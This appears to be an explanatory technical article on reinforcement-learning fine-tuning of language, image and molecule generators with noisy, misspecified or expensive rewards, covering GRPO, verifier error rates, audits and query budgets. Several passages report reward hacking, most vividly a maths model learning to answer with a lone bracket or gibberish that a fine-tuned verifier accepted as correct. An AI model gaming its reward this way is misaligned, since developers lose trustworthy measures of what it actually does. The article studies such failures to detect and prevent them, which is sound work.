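# Training generative models on noisy and expensive rewards: stability, sample efficiency and how often to query

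## What a reward does in training, and the three ways it falls short

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning changes what a generative model produces by scoring its outputs. A developer starts with a model that has already learned to imitate many examples, such as web text, photographs or known molecules. The developer then samples new outputs from the model, assigns each one a number called the reward, and adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-reward ones become more probable.

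Training on a reward can greatly improve a model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) raised the share of problems a language model solved on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, using only automatic checks of the final answer and its format as the reward. Such checks are possible in mathematics because a program can compare an answer with the known solution. For other tasks, the reward is often wrong at random, wrong in a consistent direction, or too expensive to request for every output.

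### The training loop

A generator (many papers say "policy") is, mathematically, a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt, it makes some outputs likely, others rare and most of them practically impossible. Fine-tuning on a reward shifts that distribution in four steps, which repeat:

1. Sample several outputs from the generator.
2. Obtain a score for each. One request for a score for one output is a reward query.
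3. Work out which outputs beat the others, and by how much.
4. Nudge the generator's parameters so that the better outputs become more probable and the worse ones less, then return to step 1 with the altered generator.

The generator learns only from the scores, with no reference answers to imitate, so it also learns any errors in those scores.

Scores come from several sources. A verifier is a program that returns pass or fail, such as an answer checker or a set of unit tests. Training on a verifier's scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network fitted to people's choices between outputs. Chemists use simulators and, more rarely, laboratory tests.

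None of the four steps is specific to text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes how a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Diffusion models, which mostly make images, learn to reverse a process that adds random noise to data. Flow models learn a velocity field that turns pure noise into a finished image, usually in fewer steps. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call flow models the dominant choice for recent image and video generation.

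Molecule generators propose chemical structures, some as strings of characters in a notation such as SMILES and others as graphs of atoms and bonds. *Sample Efficiency Matters* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compares 25 design methods, including generators of both kinds.

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop in a general form that covers all flow models, with a prompt or a robot's state as the input and an image or an action as the output. *Graph-GRPO* (2026) applies it to a flow model that builds molecular graphs. Flow models have to be adapted first, because the loop needs varied attempts to compare and an ordinary flow model has no randomness after its starting noise. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote the sampling equation to add noise at each step while leaving the overall distribution of images unchanged. Their image model's score then rose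 from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right number, colour and place.

Not every molecule optimiser uses the reward to train a model. In *Oracle-Budgeted Molecular Optimization with Short-Term Graph Memory*, Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026) note that REINVENT, a generator of SMILES strings, uses the reward to update its weights, while three rival methods use it only to choose which molecules to modify next.

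### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Step 3 leaves open how a score becomes a push. A widely used answer is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, typically about as large as the generator, to predict how well an output ought to score. GRPO drops that network. For each prompt it samples a group of G outputs, scores them all, and computes for each an advantage:

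$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of output i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, their typical distance from the average. Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the larger the advantage in magnitude, the stronger the effect.

Suppose a model answers one question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25. Two rewards are 0.75 above the average and six are 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight in the variance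 gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65, because a right answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rarer in the group. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though scoring them took eight queries.

This design saves memory but requires more reward queries. GRPO computes an output's advantage only by comparing it with other outputs for the same prompt, so it usually runs with far more samples per prompt than related algorithms, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. This tradeoff is good when scoring takes almost no compute, but poor when each score needs a simulation.

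Two further terms keep the update from going too far. For each output, or more commonly each token, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ratio ρ is the output's probability under the current generator divided by its probability under the version that produced it. Clipping limits this ratio. With ε at 0.2, for example, the training objective stops rewarding increases in a good output's probability beyond 20%, or decreases in a bad output's probability beyond 20%. Clipping matters only when a batch of outputs is used for several updates. The DeepSeekMath run made a single update per batch, so ρ was always 1 and clipping had no effect. For R1, DeepSeek-AI sampled 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 updates, so the choice of ε mattered. Setting it too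 low removed the learning signal from many tokens, while setting it too high risked instability. The company chose a very loose limit, ε = 10, for the first training stage of R1.

The last term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the generator's distribution has moved from that of a reference model π_ref, usually the generator before training. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest generator every 400 steps. Some methods omit the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on a rule-based verifier.

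Whether training without the penalty is safe seems to depend on the reward. When Liu and colleagues trained an image model this way on a learned score of human preference, image quality held up but variety collapsed. With a suitable penalty, the model reached the same reward and kept its image quality, but training took longer. They also report that stopping training early is no substitute for the penalty.

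### Random error, misspecification and cost

**Random error** is the fault most properly called noise. In *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write laboratory feedback as y = r(x) + ε, where r(x) is the true reward of output x and ε is an error term (not the ε of clipping). Two measurements of the same molecule may therefore differ. A verifier with random error passes a fixed share of wrong outputs and fails a fixed share of right ones, whatever those outputs look like. Subtracting both shares from one gives Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for an uninformative one. Random errors make the reward signal less clear, but a generator cannot learn to exploit them, because nothing in an output makes a lucky score more likely.

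**Misspecification** means that the reward measures the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues give the example of several papers that scored molecules by estimated LogP, which describes how readily a compound dissolves in an oily liquid rather than in water. The estimate has no upper limit and rises with every added carbon atom, so a generator can keep raising its score by adding carbon without producing a useful drug. Such errors are systematic. They depend on features of the prompt or the output, and training can teach the generator to exploit those features. Repeating the query does not help because it returns the same wrong score.

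Developers call this reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward models in its reasoning training because it had seen them lead to reward hacking. For general conversation, where no verifier exists, it used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that more steps might lead to hacking.

Verifiers also make systematic errors, although people call these noise. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguish wrong reference answers from faulty comparisons with correct ones. A wrong reference answer produces the same wrong verdict every time the question comes up. A checker that doesn't recognize two formats as equivalent rejects every correct answer written in the format it doesn't expect. Zhu and Kang rightly object to studies that flip rewards at random, because practical verifiers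 are mostly deterministic. This suggests that purely random error is more common in experiments than in practice.

**Cost** limits how many outputs can be scored, even when the reward is perfectly accurate. The simple property predictors in Gao and colleagues' benchmark return scores in milliseconds, which makes millions of queries feasible, according to *SEISMO* (2026). Uehara and colleagues mention slower sources of reward, such as laboratory experiments and human judgments of beauty.

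These defects trade off against one another. The most accurate score available, the trusted reward, usually takes more work per query, so developers train on a proxy reward that takes less and accept its errors. In *MF-LAL*, Eckmann, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off for four ways of predicting whether a compound binds to a protein, using two proteins involved in cancer. They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the chance that a method ranks an active compound above an inactive one. Guessing scores 0.5.

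- A linear regression took 0.1 seconds and reached 0.59 and 0.68 on the two proteins.
- Docking, a program that fits the molecule into a three-dimensional model of the protein and estimates the binding energy, took 4 seconds and reached 0.73 and 0.72.
- Docking against several structures of each protein took 44 to 68 seconds and reached 0.80 on both.
- A free-energy simulation, which follows the motion of the atoms, took 9 hours 20 minutes and reached 0.92 and 0.89.

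The test set held only 32 compounds, so the increase from 0.73 to 0.80 could be due to chance. The gap between plain docking and simulation is less likely to be, but simulation takes 8,400 times as long.

Eckmann and colleagues trained REINVENT for a week of computing on each reward alone, either accurate simulation or faster docking, and then judged 15 of its molecules by simulation. Training on simulation gave average binding energies of −3.9 and −2.9 kcal/mol for the two proteins, and training on docking gave −3.1 and −2.6 (lower is better). The standard deviations were between 3.4 and 5.0, so these results don't show that either reward was better. But a week allows about 150,000 dockings and only about 18 simulations run one after another, from which REINVENT can hardly have learned anything. On this evidence, training on a great many mediocre docking scores did no better than training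 on almost no scores.

Practitioners routinely trade a reward's accuracy for speed. *Compositional Flows for 3D Molecule and Synthesis Pathway Co-design* (2025) reports that Glide, a standard industrial docking program, takes about 6 minutes per compound in its most accurate setting, which forces a choice between fewer queries and less accurate ones. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Generating Covalent Inhibitor Candidates* (2026) describes a training run with tens of thousands of molecules per iteration. Full docking was impractical at that scale, so a neural network fitted to docking scores (a surrogate) replaced it. The generator was therefore trained on an approximation of docking, which is itself a proxy for real binding.

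The rule has exceptions. Checking a mathematical answer against the solution takes less computation than running a learned reward model and is harder to exploit. In *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules*, McDonald, Koscher and colleagues (2025) found that a machine-learning docking program was faster and more accurate than traditional ones, at least on the proteins they studied.

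Papers report prices less often than running times. *Cost-informed Bayesian reaction optimization* gives prices for ligands, one ingredient of the chemical reactions it studies. 25 experiments chosen without regard to price used $1,592 worth of ligands, while 40 chosen with price in mind used $1,156 worth. That is about $64 and $29 per experiment, before labour and equipment. For biological assays, McDonald and colleagues set relative costs by how long each test takes. A dose–response curve, which measures a drug's potency directly, has a relative cost of 1.

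| Reward source | Cost per query | Delay | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests or answer checker | Computer time only | Running time of the tests | Systematic: thin test coverage passes wrong programs, unfamiliar formats fail right answers (Zhu and Kang) |
| Model judge (a language model that grades outputs) | Up to 40–400 times that of a small specialised scorer (Roitman) | 0.5–5 seconds, against 10–70 milliseconds for a small scorer (Roitman) | Systematic: sensitive to the order and length of answers (*DeepSeek-R1*) |
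| Docking simulation | 0.01 of a dose–response curve (McDonald and colleagues) | 4 seconds (Eckmann and colleagues) to 6 minutes (*Compositional Flows*) | Mostly systematic: ROC-AUC of 0.72–0.73 (Eckmann and colleagues) |
| Human rater | Paid working time | Depends on the task and on staffing | Random and systematic: 62% of 600 database questions had faulty human annotations (Zhu and Kang) |
| Laboratory assay | 0.2 for a single-dose test, 1 for a dose–response curve (McDonald and colleagues) | A week for about 100 single-dose tests or 10 curves (McDonald and colleagues) | Random measurement error (Uehara and colleagues); single-dose tests track potency only moderately (McDonald and colleagues) |

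The 62% figure comes from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries that was already notorious for its mistakes, and writing a correct query is harder than saying which of two answers reads better. The figure therefore shows how bad human labels can get but is weak evidence about the usual case. The docking delays depend heavily on hardware. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) reports a version of docking for graphics processors that handles 100 molecules in seconds.

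### Counting and pricing the queries

The number of reward queries in a training run is a simple product:

queries = prompts per step × outputs per prompt × steps

Zhu and Kang trained with 64 prompts per step and 16 answers to each, or 1,024 queries per step. At that rate, 500 steps take 512,000 queries. This figure is realistic because their own run on faulty labels made three passes over 12,769 problems with 16 answers each, or about 613,000 queries. DeepSeek-AI's largest reasoning run was about ten times bigger, with 32 questions per step, 16 answers to each and 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million queries.

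At one cent each, 512,000 queries cost 5,120 dollars, which a small laboratory could afford, but at one dollar each they cost 512,000 dollars. The queries also take time. If run one after another, 512,000 dockings would take 24 days at 4 seconds each, or nearly six years at Glide's 6 minutes each. The same number of free-energy simulations would take about 545 years on Eckmann and colleagues' eight-processor server.

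So molecular designers work with far fewer reward calls. Gao and colleagues set the customary limit of 10,000 calls per run and expect methods to manage with hundreds when each call is a real experiment. *PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) allows 3,000 molecules for finding new binders and 1,000 for improving a known one. Yang and colleagues consider 1,000 true evaluations the upper end of what an academic or early-stage project can afford, and say a typical laboratory campaign tests between a handful and a few dozen molecules.

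Measuring progress also uses up queries. *LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization* (2026) reports this with unusual transparency. Of its 10,000 queries, 7,500 went to training the generator (25 steps on 30 starting molecules, with 10 attempts each) and 2,500 to testing it after every step.

At 1,024 queries a step, a budget of 10,000 runs out during the tenth step, and a budget of 1,000 does not cover the first. Reinforcement learning can still work with budgets of this size. Saturn was the best of four methods at finding new binders in Simonyan and colleagues' benchmark. It is a language model for SMILES strings that trains by reinforcement learning and reuses its high-scoring molecules. On two proteins held back for the final test, 56% of the 3,000 molecules it submitted met the targets for docking score, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, against 40%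 for the runner-up. The benchmark ran docking at its lowest search effort to save computing time.

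## Measuring a reward's errors before and during training

A developer can find out how often a reward is wrong before spending a training budget on it, by checking a sample of its scores against the trusted reward. For a reward that returns pass or fail, this audit has five steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the training set and sample one output for each from the model that is about to enter training.
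2. Score the outputs with the reward that training will use.
3. Label each output right or wrong with the trusted reward, without looking at the first score.
4. Compute the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that passed) and the false negative rate (the share of right outputs that failed).
5. Subtract both rates from one to get Youden's J, and put a confidence interval around it.

The outputs used to measure a reward's errors should come from the model being trained, because error rates can differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a biology test in which a judge's J was near zero for one model and very different for another. Several standard corrections then produced the wrong ranking of the two models with high confidence.

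Taking one output per prompt matters because errors cluster within prompts. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt. At that correlation, 800 answers to 100 prompts carry about as much information as 170 independent answers.

The trusted labels need checking too. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were right. A strong model can replace human labellers if its labels are first tested against theirs. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used GPT-4o this way after two people had labelled 1,000 of the same answers. Agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

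### How many outputs to label

Suppose an audit contains 50 right and 50 wrong outputs. The reward fails 5 of the right ones and passes 4 of the wrong ones, so the false negative rate is 10%, the false positive rate is 8% and J is 0.82. Put another way, right outputs pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 8% of the time, and J is the gap between the two. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{50} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

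and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 0.71 to 0.93.

Simple intervals can be badly wrong when the sample is small and the reward is good. Shan (2015), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, simulated medical tests with a true J of 0.9 and 20 patients in each group. Intervals from an existing resampling method almost never contained the true value. Shan's intervals, built from Wilson intervals for the two rates, contained it more than 99% of the time. For the example above, Shan's formula gives 0.66 to 0.89. Both intervals rule out a useless reward, but they are too wide to distinguish a J of 0.75 from one of 0.85. Halving the width takes about four times as many labels.

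An audit that finds no errors doesn't rule them out. If a reward passes 3% of wrong outputs, the chance that it passes none of 100 is 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. A clean record on 100 wrong outputs is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 3%. In general, when an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of wrong outputs checked, so getting it below 1% takes about 300. Even a 3% rate means that a run scoring 1,024 outputs per step, half of them wrong, rewards about 15 wrong outputs at every step.

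Reporting the two error rates is better than reporting accuracy or precision (the share of passed outputs that are right), because accuracy and precision also depend on how often the generator succeeds. In the example, precision is 92% when half the outputs are right. With the same error rates, it falls to 56% on harder prompts, where only one output in ten is right.

### Repeat queries on the same output

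A model judge that returns a grade may score the same output differently each time. Scoring each output in a sample K times measures this noise. The variance of an output's K scores, averaged over the sample, estimates the noise variance. Subtracting 1/K of the noise variance from the variance of the outputs' mean scores estimates how much the outputs' expected scores differ.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) collected 50 rounds of scores from two model judges on 29 questions. Random variation between repeated scores made up 44.7% of the variance and had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. A single score therefore had a margin of error of 1.2 points either way, while competing responses differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on average. Averaging 16 scores would cut the margin to 0.3 points if the variation were independent, but it would cost 16 times as much per output.

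Those figures compare responses across questions, whereas GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. *RAR²* (2026) therefore measures the scatter within each group. Its judge checks outputs against a list of written criteria, passing or failing each output on each criterion several times. If q is the probability that the judge passes a given output, the variance of its verdicts v splits into two parts:

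$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The variance in a judge's scores comes partly from stable differences between outputs and partly from scatter between repeated scores of the same output. A judge that tosses a coin for every query and a judge that always passes one half of the outputs and always fails the other half both have a variance of 0.25, so one query per output can't distinguish them. A second query can, because the coin-tossing judge changes its verdict half the time. *RAR²* drops criteria whose variance is unlikely to come mostly from stable differences.

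Systematic errors, such as a judge's bias towards long answers, are the same in every repeat, so the calculation counts them as real differences between outputs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes the other 55.3% of its variance to genuine differences in quality, but that share is too high because it includes these errors.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that asking a model to judge the same answer repeatedly can add little information. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, repeated verdicts on the same answer had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, even after separating right answers from wrong ones. Ten verdicts gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

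Correlation between verdicts makes repeated checks less effective than the common assumption of independence implies. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) verifies each chain of reasoning three times and treats the attempts as independent. Under that assumption, requiring all three to pass would reduce a 10% false positive rate to 0.1%. With a correlation of 0.50, the beta-binomial, which is the standard model for correlated verdicts, gives nearly 4%.

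Rewording or reformatting an output exposes more of a reward's errors than scoring the same text again. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) compares the variance of scores across reworded versions of a response with the variance across exact repeats. A ratio above one means that wording, order or layout changes the score more than random variation between repeats does. The judge's instructions also affect its accuracy. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that a stricter step-by-step grading prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3% and made models more likely to reject correct proofs. They also asked each judge for three verdicts per proof. Small models were up to 25% less consistent than frontier models but only about 10% less accurate, so consistency is a poor measure of accuracy.

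### Looking for patterns in the errors

The next step is to sort the misjudged outputs by prompt, format, length, language and closeness to the right answer. A cluster in any of these suggests a systematic error.

A developer can measure format errors with test cases whose labels are known in advance. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known mathematical answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With the default settings of math-verify, a widely used checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and even a full stop at the end of an answer could cause a rejection. These errors are trivial to fix, but a developer can't identify them from an overall error rate.

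Xin also tested near misses by shifting correct answers by one. One checker tolerated any difference of up to 0.01%, so it accepted none of these wrong answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and all of them from 10,000 upwards. Its overall acceptance rate of 16% looks like moderate noise and hides this pattern. The same checker crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of the harmless rewrites. An audit should count such cases separately, since a program that crashes on a wrong answer hasn't correctly rejected it.

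Judges that see only part of an output can make more errors when the output is long. *OSReward* (2026) tests model judges of agents that operate a computer. On one benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were false positives. The false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% once a task ran past 16 steps, because the judges couldn't tell from the last five screenshots whether the agent had finished. Errors can also depend on the language of an answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers, which found that 38.5% were right. These were most often rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

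Finding a reward's errors prompt by prompt is especially useful because a developer can repair or remove the affected prompts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) measures where unit tests accept wrong programs, task by task, before training. Sixteen samples per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

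Sorting wrong outputs by format leaves few examples in each group. If 50 wrong outputs fall into five formats of ten each, a format with no observed false positives could still have a true false-positive rate of about 26%. A cluster of false positives in a small audit is a reason to collect more examples of that kind before changing the reward.

### Verifier benchmarks and what they miss

Published benchmarks can narrow the choice of verifier before an audit. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, each labelled by at least two people. Half the answers are right, so J is twice the accuracy minus one. A harder set contains 1,000 answers on which five strong models split three to two. In that set, 70.9% of the answers are wrong, so a verifier that rejected every answer would be 70.9% accurate.

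| Verifier | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Implied J | Accuracy on the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 50.0% | 0 | 70.9% |
| math-verify (rules) | 67.0% | 0.34 | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (small model) | 81.1% | 0.62 | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 0.86 | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 0.92 | 87.9% |

GPT-4o's 72.6% on the hard set is therefore much less impressive than it looks. Math-verify's low score on the main set is also misleading for anyone training on numerical problems, because it reached 85.6% on numbers but only 51.6% on free text, which it wasn't built to compare.

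Yan and colleagues then trained a small model with five different verifiers. Verifiers with high benchmark scores improved the model more, and some with low scores made it worse. Huang and colleagues' results show why a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a verifier will work well in training.

Huang and colleagues compared rule-based and model-based verifiers on 8,000 answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based verifiers passed were right, but these verifiers recognised only 86% of right answers on average. Using a language model to recheck the rejected answers recovered some of the right ones. To improve this second check, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on verification. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the right ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and its precision rose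 from 68% to 73%.

The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the original small model but gave worse results when used in training. A 7-billion-parameter generator trained on the rules alone averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding the original model as a second check raised the average to 57.3%, while adding the fine-tuned one raised it only to 55.6%. After about 450 steps of training with the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward surged, while GPT-4o's scores for the generator's outputs diverged from it and later fell steeply. The generator had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted as correct.

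An audit of the starting model's outputs would probably have missed this, because a model seldom answers a mathematics problem with a lone bracket until training rewards it for doing so. Huang and colleagues therefore tested verifiers with 13 kinds of nonsense or manipulative answers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of the empty-symbol answers, and the version before fine-tuning accepted 23.6%. xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted 0.2%. When they trained with xVerify, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

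Such probes take little work and belong in every audit of a model-based verifier, but they don't predict exploitation with certainty. The original small model was nearly as vulnerable to empty symbols as the fine-tuned one, yet the generator never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a stronger generator might exploit it.

### Repeating the audit during training

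An audit covers only the outputs that the developer sampled, and training changes what the model produces. Even the rule-based checkers recognised a smaller share of right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training. This makes published results easier to compare, but the measurement at the end comes too late to save a run. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the training reward and GPT-4o's scores diverged at around step 450, 400 or 200, depending on the dataset. In the arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), one false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50.

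When the trusted reward takes almost no time or money to compute, a developer can repeat the audit at every training step. Egashira and colleagues audited the 256 outputs that each step already produced, since a program could compute the correct sums. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) similarly ran unit tests to track the accuracy of a model-based verifier as the generator changed.

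When the trusted reward is more expensive, a reasonable schedule is to audit 100 fresh outputs every 50 steps, with an extra audit whenever the training reward jumps. On one of Huang and colleagues' datasets, the gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's scores reached about 0.2. With 100 labels, the estimate of that gap would be accurate to within about 0.08, compared with about 0.025 for the 1,000 labels they used at each checkpoint. Over 500 steps, the 11 scheduled audits, including one before training, would require 1,100 trusted labels. Huang and colleagues' runs scored 8,192 outputs per step, or 4.1 million in 500 steps, so these audits would add less than 0.03% to the number of queries.

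The money and time needed for audits depend on the trusted reward. At one dollar per label, the 11 audits cost 1,100 dollars, and a person who needs five minutes per label would spend about 92 hours on them. With Eckmann and colleagues' free-energy simulations, the audits would take 428 days on one server. A chemist using these simulations can check only a handful of molecules at a time. The highest-scoring molecules are the best ones to check for exploitation, but a sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate J.

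## What random errors do to each update, and how to correct for them

If the errors are random, the two error rates from an audit are enough to calculate how much of the learning signal remains. As long as J is above zero, the average update still points in the right direction but is smaller.

### Why the signal shrinks by J

Write f₊ for the false positive rate and f₋ for the false negative rate. A wrong output passes with probability f₊, so its average observed reward is f₊. A right output passes with probability 1 − f₋. The gap between these averages is 1 − f₊ − f₋, which is J. If r is the true reward (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and r̃ is the observed one, a single line covers both cases:

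$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = f_+ + J\,r$$

Now suppose the generator solves a prompt a share s of the time. The average observed reward for that prompt is f₊ + Js. Subtracting this from an output's own expected reward gives

$$(f_+ + J\,r) - (f_+ + J\,s) = J\,(r - s)$$

The false positive rate cancels, leaving the error-free advantage multiplied by J. If f₊ is 10% and f₋ is 20%, J is 0.7, so on a prompt that the generator solves half the time, a correct output's average advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.35.

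This result applies directly to Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that random errors multiply Dr. GRPO's expected reward gradient by exactly J.

Random errors shorten the average update without shrinking the random scatter around it to match. A developer could make up for the shorter update by raising the learning rate, but that also amplifies the scatter. Averaging over N outputs reduces the scatter in proportion to 1/√N, so the ratio of the average update to the scatter grows as J√N. Keeping that ratio constant requires N to grow as 1/J². A verifier with a J of 0.7 therefore needs about twice as many samples as a perfect verifier, and one with a J of 0.3 needs about eleven times as many.

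Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, so its J is 0.90 and, by the rule, training with it needs 1.2 times as many samples. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.50 and training with it needs four times as many.

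The 1/J² rule is rough because it assumes that the verdicts' errors are independent, that sampling scatter is the main limit on the run, and that observed rewards vary about as much as true ones. The last assumption holds for prompts of medium difficulty but fails for hard ones. With the 10% and 20% error rates above and a generator that is right one time in ten, the variance of the rewards rises from 0.09 to 0.14. Training then takes 3.2 times as many samples as it would without errors, instead of twice as many as the rule predicts.

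### What dividing by the group's spread changes

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's observed rewards, and errors change that standard deviation too. In the earlier example, two of eight answers were right and got advantages of about +1.73, while the six wrong ones got −0.58. If the verifier rejects one of the right answers, the average reward falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331. The other right answer then gets about +2.65, and the rejected one gets about −0.38, the same as the wrong answers.

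Training now discourages one right answer and encourages the other more than before. Their advantages add up to +2.27 instead of +3.46, or 65% of the original total. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the total would fall to exactly half, so the smaller standard deviation makes up part of the loss. If the verifier rejects both right answers, all eight rewards are equal and the group provides no learning signal.

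A false positive instead raises the standard deviation. If one wrong answer passes, all three accepted answers get +1.29. For the two right ones, that is 75% of the push they would have had without the error, compared with 83% when rewards aren't divided by the standard deviation.

For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues derive an average shrinkage of

$$J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards over everything the generator might answer to that prompt, and σ̃ is that of the observed rewards. This means that J alone no longer settles how much signal survives. The table applies the formula to two verifiers that both have a J of 0.7.

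| Share of answers that are right | 30% false positives, no false negatives | No false positives, 30% false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Errors do the most damage when they affect the more common kind of answer. False positives are therefore worse on hard prompts, where most answers are wrong, and false negatives are worse on easy prompts, where most are right. However, the formula assumes large groups. On a hard prompt with many false negatives, a group of eight often contains no accepted answer, so the advantage of false negatives over false positives is much smaller than the table shows.

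### Errors that reverse a whole group

Sometimes errors strike a whole group together. Plesner and colleagues tested this by reversing every unit-test result in a group with probability p, drawing afresh each time the prompt came up. In the eight-answer example, a reversal turns two passes into six. The standard deviation stays at 0.433, so each advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. If A is the error-free advantage, the expected advantage is

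$$(1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

Both error rates equal p here, so J = 1 − 2p. The simple scaling by J is therefore exact for whole-group reversals, even with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. At p = 0.1, 80% of the signal remains, and at p = 0.5 none does.

Errors that affect each answer independently can have the same rates and expected rewards as errors that reverse a whole group's scores, yet produce different advantages. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a whole-group reversal passes all of them, so every advantage is still zero. With independent 10% errors, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer passes. If only one passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 despite being as wrong as the others, because dividing by a small spread amplifies small score gaps. These undeserved advantages favour no particular kind of answer and cancel over many groups, but they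 add variance to every update.

Plesner and colleagues' runs on basic Python problems fit this account. Without errors, an 8-billion-parameter model finished with an average unit-test reward of 0.884. At p = 0.1, the average was 0.883 when errors reversed whole groups and 0.863 when they reversed single outputs. The single-output figure comes from only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

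They also tried deciding separately whether to fail every right answer in a group and whether to pass every wrong one. The expected advantage is again J times the error-free one. Swapping the two error rates changes nothing, so they can't tell from this design which type of error does more harm.

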